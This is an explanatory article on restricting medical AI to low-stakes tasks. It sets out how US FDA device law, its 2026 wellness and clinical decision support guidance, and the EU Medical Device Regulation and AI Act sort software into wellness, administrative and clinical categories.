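# Restricting AI to low-stakes tasks as a safety strategy in regulated medicine

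## What does it mean to keep medical AI to low-stakes tasks?

United States medical device law classifies software by the purpose its maker intends. Software that diagnoses disease or directs treatment generally needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale. Software that encourages people to exercise or helps a clinic with its paperwork mostly does not. Task scoping uses this distinction as a safety strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). A developer limits an AI system to named tasks, and everyone relies on that limit for safety. In medicine, these are low-stakes tasks, where a mistake should do little harm.

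Suppose three companies license the same AI model, the kind that runs a chatbot. One sells it to the public as a wellness coach that suggests bedtimes and walking goals. Another sells it to clinics as a note-taking tool that drafts the record of a visit. The third sells it to doctors as a diagnostic aid that names the most likely disease based on the symptoms and test results the doctor enters. The model could attempt any of these jobs.

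The products differ in legal status. Judging by FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for the agency's digital health advisory committee, the wellness coach is probably not a medical device, because Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. FDA also has a policy of leaving low-risk wellness products alone, which it renewed in January 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. The note-taking tool is probably not a device either, because a separate exclusion covers administrative support of a health care facility. The diagnostic aid is a device, since it analyzes a particular patient and gives the doctor a specific answer to use in diagnosis, and FDA would expect to oversee it. If the wellness coach began sending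 health reminders to people with a chronic disease, it might become a device under enforcement discretion, meaning that the rules would cover it but FDA would choose not to enforce them.

The example is only partly invented. The FDA pointed out that one underlying model could serve both a tool that finds tumor tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) listed 16 health applications built on language models, found mostly through a search in November 2024. Their uses ranged from clinical documentation to symptom assessment, and none was approved as a medical device in the European Union or the United States. One was a blood-pressure tracker whose "AI Doctor" ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can be used for almost any task. The properly reviewed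 diagnostic aid is the invented part, since MedTech Dive reported that, as of September 2026, no medical device on the market was using generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content) in a regulated way.

### What makes software a medical device

Congress defined "device" in section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*. The definition takes in instruments, machines, implants and similar articles, along with their components and accessories. Such an article is a device if it meets any one of these conditions:

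- an official compendium, the National Formulary or the United States Pharmacopeia, recognizes it;
- its purpose is use in diagnosing disease or other conditions, or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease;
- its purpose is to affect the structure or any function of the body.

Another clause separates devices from drugs by specifying that a device does not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in the body or by being metabolized. The final sentence excludes certain software functions that Congress listed elsewhere in the Act, including those of the wellness coach and the note-taking tool.

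Apart from the compendium, everything here depends on the product's intended purpose. A scalpel is a device because it is sold for cutting patients, while a kitchen knife is not a device even though it could make a surgical incision.

The legal name for this purpose is intended use (European law has "intended purpose"). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines it as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling. "Objective" means that a regulator infers the intent from outward signs, such as advertising or the product's design, and does not have to accept the maker's own account. Intended use can be broad or narrow. FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue. A maker who adds "for making incisions in the cornea" to the labeling has added a more specialized indication,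 which can affect how FDA classifies the product.

For AI, this means the law applies to the product and usually not to the model inside it. FDA observed in its 2024 paper that the companies building large general models typically do not make them for any one product and generally do not intend them as devices. A second company that adapts the model for a clinical purpose becomes the device manufacturer.

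### Risk classes and review before sale

Once a product counts as a device, the amount of regulation depends on its risk. FDA has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes. FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes the classes, and FDA's *Regulatory Controls* describes the obligations that go with them.

| Class | Risk | What the maker must meet | Usual route to market |
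|---|---|---|---|
| I | Lowest | General controls: registration, good manufacturing practice, labeling rules, reports of adverse events | Mostly exempt from review |
| II | Moderate | General controls plus special controls, such as performance standards or patient registries | 510(k) notification |
| III | Highest: supports life, goes into the body as an implant, or may pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury | General controls plus premarket approval | Premarket approval application |

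In a 510(k) submission, the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate, in its intended use, technology and, where needed, test performance. A new type of device with no predicate is placed in class III by default, however low its risk. The maker can file a De Novo request to move it to a lower class, which FDA can grant if general controls, with or without special controls, give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Premarket approval is the most demanding route because it requires valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, including clinical evidence, which only some 510(k) and De Novo submissions require.

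The company with the diagnostic aid therefore has a lot of work to do. FDA indicated in 2024 that it might want the model's design specifications, settings and built-in instructions, along with information about how its original developer trained it, which the device maker may not be able to get. The agency also thought a generative product would probably fail the comparison with an older, non-generative predicate, even with the same intended use, because the technology raises different questions of safety. As long as the wellness coach and the note-taking tool stay outside the device definition, their companies don't have to give FDA any of this information, register the products, test them for the agency or report to it when something goes wrong.

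### What a general-purpose model is

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can attempt almost any task described in words. FDA and many researchers use "foundation model" to mean much the same thing. Developers train the model on so much text, and often images, that they cannot know everything in the data. The model learns statistical relationships between words, pixels and other elements of the data, and it responds to a request by predicting what content should follow, a process that isn't tied to any one task.

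Conventional medical software usually takes structured inputs, such as a number typed into a field. A general-purpose model accepts free text, and sometimes pictures or documents, so the user decides what to enter. Its outputs are also open-ended. The model writes a new answer each time, and that answer can change when the question is repeated or slightly reworded. Some answers will be hallucinations, meaning false content that may look authentic.

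FDA gave the example of an app in which a user enters an herb and a drug and learns whether the medical literature records an interaction between them. The conventional version is low-risk, and FDA generally does not actively regulate it. A version built on a generative model could have the same intended use but, without sufficient controls, might invent an interaction or recommend a different combination of herb and drug, which amounts to directing treatment.

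This openness makes testing hard. In August 2026, FDA's device center published a discussion paper on generative AI, which Eglovitch (2026) quotes in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The center wrote that evaluators have traditionally tested a representative sample of a device's inputs and outputs, but that the range may be too large for this to be practical with generative devices. The center is seeking comments on the paper, which does not change policy, according to FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

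### Rules that ignore capability

A rule is capability-agnostic if it depends on what a product is for and not on what it can do. The threshold questions in American device law are capability-agnostic, and the clearest current example is FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), whose present version dates from January 29. Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives information or recommendations for decisions about a patient's care. Some CDS for clinicians is not a device. Under the guidance, this depends on the software's purpose, its intended user, the type of data it takes in, and whether a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations, but not on how good the software is at medicine.

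In one of FDA's examples, a program predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, for a clinician to consider. FDA intends to exercise enforcement discretion over this program. If the program instead predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA treats it as a device that it will actively oversee. Both versions could use the same underlying model, but they inform different decisions.

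FDA's guidance doesn't hold a more powerful model to a stricter test than a weaker one. It does recommend that developers describe their algorithm in plain language, and it mentions AI techniques as one example of a method they might describe, but the purpose is to let a clinician check a recommendation. *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, a commentary by the consultancy Hardian Health, also reads the guidance as being about what tools are used for, though it slightly overstates the point by saying that the guidance makes no assessment of how they work.

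The label describes only how the law decides whether a product is a device. Once a product is a device, FDA looks at its technology as well as its intended use, as the trouble with 510(k) comparisons shows. Design can also count as evidence of what a maker intends. But the law has no rule that makes a product a device simply because it could do clinical work. If the maker of the wellness coach replaces its model with a far stronger one and keeps the product's purpose the same, the upgrade does not by itself change the coach's legal status.

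### The argument behind task scoping

As a safety strategy, task scoping rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Regulators can sort tasks by their stakes in advance.
2. The product stays within its task.
3. Users stay within it too.
4. Errors in low-stakes tasks do little harm, or someone catches them in time.

The conclusion is that an AI system assigned to low-stakes tasks will do little harm, whatever else it can do. Much of the appeal is that, if the argument is sound, nobody has to measure everything a general-purpose model can do before a clinic uses it to draft letters, and regulators can focus on the products that diagnose and treat.

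The conclusion depends on all four premises. For example, it fails if a high-stakes task is classified as low-stakes. Suppose a clinic uses software to order its waiting list, and the law classifies this as scheduling. If the order determines how long a patient with an alarming symptom waits, the software can cause serious harm even when it does only that task and its users use it as intended.

This strategy assumes that the product stays within its task. Developers of older software had to do little to ensure this, because a product such as an appointment calendar has no means of suggesting a drug. A general-purpose model does, so its developer has to keep it within its task by instructing the model, filtering its answers or restricting what people can enter. The herb-and-drug app illustrates what would happen if these measures failed.

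The premise about users covers cases where the product stays within its task but a user applies its output outside it. For example, suppose the wellness coach never mentions disease but congratulates a user on a healthy resting heart rate. The user, who has been having palpitations, takes this as an all-clear and cancels a doctor's appointment.

Restricting AI to low-stakes tasks relies on errors being either small or corrected before anyone acts on them. The wellness coach relies mostly on its errors being small, since a badly chosen bedtime means some lost sleep. A wrong dose in a patient's record is a serious error, so the note-taking tool qualifies only if the clinician reads the draft and corrects it before anyone acts on it.

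None of this has to hold without exception, since the conclusion is that harm will be low, not zero. Total harm depends on how often a product or its users stray from low-stakes tasks, how often that leads to a bad answer, and how much harm a bad answer can do. It also depends on the number of conversations. If one in 10,000 strays, an app with five million conversations will have 500 that do. A more capable model could reduce total harm by giving better answers when it strays, or increase it because people may be more tempted to ask things it was never sold to answer.

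## Where does US law separate wellness, administrative and clinical software?

Congress made most of these distinctions in section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The 21st Century Cures Act added that section when it became law on December 13, 2016. Paragraph (1) lists five kinds of software function that are not devices.

| Exclusion | What it covers | Main conditions | Can FDA take it back under 520(o)(3)? |
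|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Administrative support | Billing, appointment schedules, inventory, business analytics, population health management, laboratory workflow and similar work for a health care facility | None beyond the administrative purpose | No |
| (B) Healthy lifestyle | Software that maintains or encourages a healthy lifestyle | No relation to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating disease | No |
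| (C) Patient records | Electronic equivalents of a paper chart | Health professionals, or people they supervise, create or review the records; certified health IT; no analysis for diagnosis or treatment | Yes |
| (D) Data display | Storing, transferring, converting or showing test results, device data and professionals' findings | No interpretation or analysis of the data | Yes |
| (E) Certain decision support | Recommendations to health professionals | Four criteria, described below | Yes |

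Administrative support is the only exclusion without a clause barring diagnosis, treatment or the analysis of patient data. Congress relied on the word "administrative" and a list of examples, some of which are close to patient care. Population health management, for example, can include choosing which patients get a call from a nurse. Read literally, "appointment schedules" would cover the waiting-list software described earlier.

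Section 520(o)(3) allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services to bring a software function back under device law after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must publish a proposed order with the supporting evidence, take public comments for at least 30 days and then issue a final order. In making the finding, the Secretary must consider how likely and how severe harm would be if the software didn't perform as intended, the extent to which it is meant to support a professional's judgment, whether that professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for its output, and who will use it and where.

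This power covers patient records, data display and decision support, but not administrative or wellness software. Leaving those two out would make sense if they could do little harm, but advocates of task scoping have to show that. If a scheduling program turned out to delay urgent appointments, FDA could not use this power against it, however strong the evidence.

FDA could also argue that the function never qualified for the exclusion, for example because a supposed lifestyle app was really for managing diabetes. Section 520(o)(4) also preserves FDA's authority over software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest risk class. Congress did not limit that clause to particular exclusions, so on its face it covers wellness and administrative software too, although it looks like a poor fit for most such software.

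The choice of exclusion can therefore matter even when two exclusions lead to the same result. Judging by FDA's 2024 briefing paper, the note-taking tool in the opening example falls under administrative support. If its maker relied on the patient-records exclusion instead, the tool would have to be part of certified health IT and could not analyze the record for diagnosis or treatment. FDA could also withdraw that exclusion.

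### Wellness products

Congress excluded only software functions, so the maker of a wristband can't rely on the healthy-lifestyle exclusion for the hardware. FDA covers such products, along with some software that mentions disease, in its guidance *General Wellness* (2026), whose current version is dated January 6. FDA does not intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices or, if they are, whether they comply with device rules. Guidance isn't binding, so FDA could withdraw this policy for a wristband more easily than it could regulate software that Congress has excluded.

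To qualify for the wellness policy, a product must have only wellness uses and present a low risk. Its maker can claim that it helps with matters such as sleep, fitness, stress and weight. The maker can also mention a chronic disease if experts generally accept that healthy habits affect it and the claim is modest enough. For example, the maker of an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise can say that this tracking "may help living well with anxiety." The policy no longer applies if the maker claims that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder.

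FDA's test for low risk focuses mostly on physical danger and gives much less attention to bad information. A product fails if it is invasive, is implanted, or uses a technology, such as lasers or radiation, that could hurt people without specific regulatory controls. In an example about software that records workouts, FDA acknowledges inaccuracy as a risk but concludes that the technology is safe enough if the maker doesn't claim it has a use related to disease. On that reasoning, a product's risk depends partly on how its maker describes it. This is a weak test for a chatbot, where the main hazard is wrong advice.

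The biggest change in January concerns products that estimate blood pressure, blood glucose, blood oxygen and other measurements without piercing the skin, for example with an optical sensor. In a 2025 dispute with the wearable maker WHOOP, FDA had treated any estimate of blood pressure as inherently medical, a position that the agency has now left behind, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026). These products can now count as general wellness products if their outputs are solely for wellness uses and they meet six conditions:

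- they are non-invasive and are not implants;
- they involve no technology that may endanger people without specific regulatory controls;
- their purpose is not to diagnose, cure, mitigate, prevent or treat a disease;
- they are not meant to replace a device that FDA has authorized;
- they make no claims, and have no functions or outputs, that prompt or guide a specific clinical action;
- they show no values that mimic clinical ones, unless someone has validated those values.

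For example, a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure to help its wearer assess activity and recovery qualifies if the blood pressure values are valid. A wearable that estimates glucose with microneedles does not qualify, even if its maker tells people with diabetes not to use it, because the needles pierce the skin. FDA officials said at a town hall for industry on February 11 that software that gives lifestyle advice using glucose readings from a separate medical device might qualify.

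Products must be validated, but the officials said that the policy sets no specific requirements for validation. They encouraged manufacturers to consider existing standards. Manufacturers can do the testing themselves and keep the results private, in which case FDA may ask for a summary. The officials also said that wellness products that refer to chronic disease don't perform this kind of sensing, so an app with the claim about living well with type 2 diabetes can't also have its own glucose sensor.

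The guidance is less clear about what a product can tell users about a reading. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a legal commentary, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) found it inconsistent. A product can show clinical-looking values if they are valid, but not diagnostic thresholds. It can suggest seeing a health professional when a reading falls outside "ranges appropriate for general wellness use," but it can't call the reading abnormal, name a condition or give a clinical threshold. Gonzalez and Newberger pointed out that a wellness range distinct from the clinical one was a new idea, and that it was unclear how anyone would set it. They also expected that advice to see a doctor without a reason would confuse people.

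FDA officials partly answered this at the February town hall, where they explained that a wellness range can coincide with a clinical one. For instance, a resting heart rate of 100 beats per minute is an accepted threshold for tachycardia, an abnormally fast heartbeat. A wellness product can send a notice at that threshold as long as the notice leaves out the number and the name of the condition. The notice can tell users that their resting heart rate has been high for a few days and that they should check with a doctor if this is unexpected, but it can't use colors or sounds that mark the result as abnormal. It can, however, include numbers if the user chose the threshold or if the numbers reflect what is typical for that user.

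The product can detect a possible medical problem and act on it, but its notice can't name the problem. This approach works less well for blood pressure than for heart rate. If a company changed only the measurement in FDA's sample notice, the notice would read "your blood pressure was high," and the same guidance lists high blood pressure as a chronic disease. It isn't clear whether FDA would treat this notice as naming a disease.

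### The four criteria for decision support

Software that helps clinicians make decisions has the most complicated exclusion. It is non-device CDS only if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E):

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analyzing a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (which tests samples such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
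2. Its purpose is to display, analyze or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when making a decision about an individual patient.

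Criteria 1 and 2 concern the software's input data. A radiologist's written report is medical information, while the scan is a medical image. FDA also counts an ordinary photograph as a medical image when software analyzes it for a medical purpose, so a phone photo of a mole would qualify.

The boundary between a measurement and a pattern is harder to find. A single laboratory glucose result is medical information, while the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. FDA recognizes a continuum between the two and relies on examples. Software that analyzes hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration fails criterion 1, but software that predicts hospitalization from similar daily readings passes it. The latter is still a device because it fails other criteria.

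Criterion 3 is about the form of the output. FDA interprets "recommendations" as options for a professional to weigh along with everything else they know about the patient. A prioritized list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat meets the criterion, but a specific diagnosis or treatment directive does not.

FDA recommends that a maker seeking to meet criterion 4 identify the software's inputs and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data. In one of FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The program is a device because the clinician can't tell which inputs it used, whether the training cases resemble their own patients, or which variables drove the recommendation.

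A company that builds on a general-purpose model may have trouble here, since it may know little about the model's training data. But FDA's list is a set of recommendations, so a company can use another approach that still lets the professional review the basis for the output.

### What changed in January 2026

In its 2022 guidance, FDA treated software that gave a clinician one specific answer as a device, and it counted a risk score for a particular disease as a specific answer. FDA deleted both statements from the 2026 version, as Gonzalez and Newberger noted. FDA still considers a specific output to fail criterion 3, but it now intends to exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The result for developers is much the same as an exclusion, except that the software remains a device and FDA can withdraw its discretion.

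The guidance illustrates the policy by pairing functions that FDA will leave alone with slightly different ones that it will oversee. Officials gave the reasons for the difference at a town hall in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). These are some of the pairs:

| FDA leaves this function alone | A change that brings oversight | Criterion it then fails |
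|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | 4 |
| Drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, with a specific diagnostic recommendation | Also analyzes the image | 1 |
| Drafts the same summary | Uses information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources | 2 |
| Recommends one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | 1 |
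| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care | Does this for acute back pain after an injury | 4 |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action | 4 |

In every case that FDA leaves alone, a professional has to consider or review the output. These tasks aren't low-stakes in the ordinary sense, since an estimate of whether someone will survive a lung transplant could affect whether they get one. FDA is relying on clinicians to catch mistakes, which only works if they check the output. A later section examines whether they do.

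The radiology pair is relevant to general-purpose models because many of them accept both text and images. Under FDA's enforcement discretion, a model can draft the summary and suggest a diagnosis from findings that a radiologist pastes in, but a product that analyzes an attached scan is functioning as a device. The requirement for accepted sources could also be hard to meet, because the developer of a general-purpose model may not be able to trace a recommendation to a textbook or guideline.

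The National Law Review pointed out that FDA has not explained how it will decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. FDA's examples suggest a generous reading. One is software that writes a treatment plan for cognitive impairment based partly on the patient's preferences. If preferences affect the plan, there was presumably more than one reasonable plan. The back pain software chooses between conservative management and referral to a surgeon, so FDA seems to mean that only one option is appropriate for the particular patient. If so, the exemption depends on a clinical judgment that the software itself has to make.

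FDA also moved time-critical use from criterion 3 to criterion 4, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The move affects which software FDA's new discretion policy covers, although Gonzalez and Newberger thought it changed nothing in practice because software that fails either criterion is a device. The policy covers software that fails only criterion 3. If urgency had counted only under that criterion, a program that predicts a heart attack within a day might have escaped oversight, but it fails criterion 4, so the policy doesn't cover it.

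FDA made this change in two steps. The January 6 version of the guidance still had at least one passage that treated urgency as a reason to fail criterion 3, which the National Law Review suspected was an oversight. On January 29, FDA deleted a reference to time-critical decision-making as a "minor correction" and reissued the guidance. The agency still gives no general cutoff for what counts as time-critical. It treats a prediction for the next 24 hours as time-critical, but not a prediction of one-year survival after a transplant. Gonzalez and Newberger couldn't tell which time frames in between would need review.

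FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January documents as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Law firms were more restrained. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) calls the CDS revision a useful clarification but not a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* likewise says FDA did not rewrite its policies wholesale. Gonzalez and Newberger saw a larger change, which FDA made without asking for public comment, and worried that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if they weren't properly validated.

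The change is substantial for some products. In 2024, FDA would have expected to oversee the diagnostic aid from the opening example, which names a single most likely disease. In one of the 2026 examples, software gives a clinician a list of possible diagnoses, or a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable, and FDA does not intend to oversee it. The diagnostic aid could probably qualify for the same treatment if its maker had it list plausible alternatives and let the doctor review its reasoning. If it always names one disease, even when others are nearly as likely, it remains a device that FDA would oversee.

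### Products with several functions

Congress defined the exclusions by software function, and a single product can have many functions. Under section 520(o)(2), FDA can't regulate a non-device function just because it is in the same product as a device function. But when FDA assesses the device function, it can consider how the other functions affect it. *Multiple Function Device Products* (FDA, 2020) describes the agency's policy.

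Suppose a company combines the note-taking tool with a diagnostic aid that FDA oversees. FDA can review the diagnostic function, including whether a mistake in a drafted note, such as a missing symptom, would lead to a wrong diagnosis. It can't regulate the drafting itself, so a wrong dose in a note that never reaches the diagnostic function is outside its review, even though the error could hurt the patient just as badly.

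This system is easiest to apply when each function has its own code and screen. With a general-purpose model, one text box and one model may serve every purpose, so the functions are separated mainly by the company's description of what it intends. A doctor can ask the note-taking tool what might be causing a patient's cough without opening a different part of the program. If the company never intended the tool to answer such questions, it can argue that the product has no diagnostic function. FDA could respond that the design and marketing show otherwise.

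### Patients and general-purpose models

The CDS exclusion applies only to software for health care professionals, meaning people licensed, registered or certified to provide health care. Software that gives the same recommendations to patients or their caregivers meets the definition of a device. In the CDS guidance, FDA refers developers of this software to its existing digital health policies. Under some of those policies, FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements, so a patient-facing tool can be a device and still reach the public without review.

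None of the examples in the CDS guidance is a general-purpose chatbot. To apply the four criteria, a maker has to know what data the software will receive, what kind of output it will produce and who will read that output. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot knows none of this for certain. A nurse might use it to look up a guideline, and a patient might then send it a photo of a rash and ask about it.

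According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the 2026 update to the wellness guidance only partly addressed the growing regulatory uncertainty about wearables and AI applications such as wellness chatbots, by describing how the policy applies to wearables.

### One patient, four outputs

An invented patient shows how little may separate the categories. He is 61, smokes and has high blood pressure, for which he takes one drug. His clinic's records include his last two blood pressure readings, some laboratory results and his appointments. His wristband records his sleep and resting heart rate. One general-purpose model could write all of these outputs from his data:

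| Category | Reader | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Wellness | The patient | "You slept about five hours a night this week, and your resting heart rate was higher than usual for you. A regular bedtime may help you feel more rested." |
| Administrative | The clinic's receptionist | "Follow-up visit due this month. Openings on Tuesday at 10:00 and Thursday at 2:30. Insurance details are current." |
| Non-device CDS | His doctor | "Last two readings: 152/94 and 149/92, on one drug. Guideline options: raise the dose, add a second drug, or check whether he takes the first one regularly. No recent kidney test on file." (with links to the guideline and a description of the method) |
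| Device | His doctor | "High risk of a heart attack in the next 24 hours. Send him to the emergency department now." |

The wellness message compares the patient only with himself. It would no longer qualify as a wellness message if it continued, "Your heart rate went above 100, which suggests tachycardia," because it would then include a clinical threshold and name a condition. FDA accepts claims like "A regular bedtime may help living well with high blood pressure" for some wellness products, but adding one here would probably still be a problem because the message also reports a measurement from the wristband's sensor. The maker couldn't use the CDS exclusion in either case, because the reader is a patient.

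The receptionist's message would no longer be purely administrative if it read "Give him the Tuesday opening, because his readings put him at high risk of a stroke." The words after "because" are a clinical assessment, and the CDS exclusion would not cover the software unless the receptionist is also a health care professional. The maker could still argue that the software only schedules appointments, a function Congress listed by name. The software is harder to classify if it makes the same assessment but moves the patient up the list without displaying a reason. The receptionist would see only an appointment time, so a regulator would have to examine how the software works to find the clinical judgment.

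Replacing the doctor's list of options with "Add a second drug" would make the software fail criterion 3, because that is a specific treatment directive. FDA would not intervene if adding a drug were the only clinically appropriate option, but the original list had three. The software can also become a device without any change in wording if the company sends the same list to the patient's phone, because it is then making treatment recommendations to someone who isn't a health care professional.

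The words "in the next 24 hours" and "now" are decisive in the device output. Without them and the instruction to send him to the emergency department, the message would be "High risk of a heart attack." That is close to FDA's example of software that predicts future cardiovascular events, which the agency would not regulate if the software met the other criteria. A heart attack would be just as serious, but FDA would expect the doctor to have time to check the prediction before acting on it.

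## Do Europe, the UK and Australia draw the lines in the same places?

The European Union (EU) has no equivalent of the American exclusion for clinical decision support. If the 61-year-old patient's doctor worked in France, software that offered three guideline options for his blood pressure would be a medical device, and its maker would generally need an outside assessment before selling it. The United Kingdom and Australia have their own rules. All of these systems start from a product's purpose, but they sometimes differ on which purposes need oversight.

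### How the EU decides what is a device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease. The evidence of that purpose is the manufacturer's label, instructions, sales materials and clinical evaluation. FDA can also use a product's design as evidence.

The main guide to applying the definition is the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), known as MDCG 2019-11. The group represents the member states, and its guidance isn't binding. Revision 1 came out on June 17, 2025, according to the European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). In a draft from the month before, the group set out five questions:

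1. Is the product software, meaning instructions that turn input data into output data?
2. Is it an accessory to a medical device, or does it control or influence one? If so, it falls under device law on that basis.
3. Does it do more than store, transmit, losslessly compress or simply search for data?
4. Does it do this for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it have a medical purpose of its own?

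Software that isn't tied to another device is itself a device only if the answer to each of the last three questions is yes. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) describes the published revision in much the same way.

Fitness apps and software for invoicing or staff planning have no medical purpose. A medical atlas, or a treatment pathway that isn't directed at a particular patient, fails question 4. Software that combines general medical knowledge with a patient's data to recommend treatment passes every question, even if a doctor reviews each recommendation.

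Some software that looks administrative also counts as a device. The group includes a laboratory module that uses patient data to judge how critical each test is and automatically reorders the queue, but not a hospital's appointment and billing system. By analogy, the waiting-list software described earlier would probably be a device in the EU if it ranked patients by their symptoms, though US law might exclude it as scheduling software.

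None of the five questions is about how much harm the software could do. The group wrote in the draft that the risk of harm "is not a criterion" for deciding whether software is a device.

The leading court case is *Snitem and Philips France* (C-329/16), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2017, under the law that preceded the current regulation. The case concerned software that helped doctors prescribe drugs. The court held that a software function is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even if it doesn't act directly on the body. Other functions of the same program, such as storing records, don't become devices as a result.

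The court treated intended purpose as decisive, which leaves open how much weight the manufacturer's own description should carry. Khan and Saeed contrast a formalist reading, which accepts the description, with a functional one, which also considers how the software will foreseeably influence decisions about individual patients. Their example is a program that moves head scans with a suspected bleed to the top of a radiologist's list. Its maker could call this workflow management, since a radiologist still reads every scan. Khan and Saeed prefer the functional reading because a bleed the program misses could wait longer for treatment, and they acknowledge that regulators already treat such programs as devices in practice. The formalist reading gives companies more certainty, because before launch a maker knows its own description but can only predict how doctors will respond to the product.

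### Rule 11

Once software is a device, Rule 11 of the regulation determines its risk class in most cases. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. The Medical Device Coordination Group included a rough guide in its draft:

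| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

A program that ranks chemotherapy options for a doctor is in class IIa because it only informs the decision, even though cancer is a critical condition. A program that diagnoses acute strokes from images to guide treatment is in class III.

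Class I doesn't appear in the guide. The maker of class I software can usually declare that the product meets the rules, but software in a higher class needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organization that a member state has designated. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, wrote that Rule 11 leaves virtually no medical device software in class I.

The group did find a few examples for class I, including an app that predicts fertile days to help people conceive. Contraception software could make the same prediction, but a separate rule puts it in class IIb. An error has different consequences in the two uses, so sorting by purpose also sorts by stakes here.

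### The AI Act and the planned revision

The EU's AI Act attaches further duties to many of these devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU laws and needs a third-party assessment. The Medical Device Regulation is one of those laws, so AI software in class IIa or above is generally high-risk. Its provider's duties will include managing the quality of training data, keeping logs, testing for accuracy and making human oversight possible. A note-taking tool that isn't a device avoids most of these duties, though Khan and Saeed point out that the Act's transparency rules can still apply to it.

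The high-risk duties don't apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law in July 2026 and postponed the duties to August 2, 2028. Systems of a type already lawfully on the market by then won't have to meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify which duties it will limit because laws such as the device regulation already provide equivalent protection.

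A separate plan to revise the device rules was still a proposal in early December 2026. The European Commission put it forward on December 16, 2025, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). According to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), a Spanish news report from November 25, the European Parliament was due to vote on it in December. The Council, which represents the national governments, also has to agree before the plan can become law.

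Commentators disagree about how much the plan would change for software. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) expected some software to move to a lower class and no longer need a notified body, but Solicitors Journal, in *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, argued that the new Rule 11 would largely confirm that almost all medical device software belongs in at least class IIa. Part of the problem is the wording, and the industry association COCIR complained in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that "inform," "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation.

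If software moves to a lower class and no longer needs a third-party assessment, it would generally avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties too. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission also wants device law to become the primary framework for AI in medical devices. The Digital Omnibus made a similar change for machinery but not for medical devices.

### Scribes and consumer software in Britain and Australia

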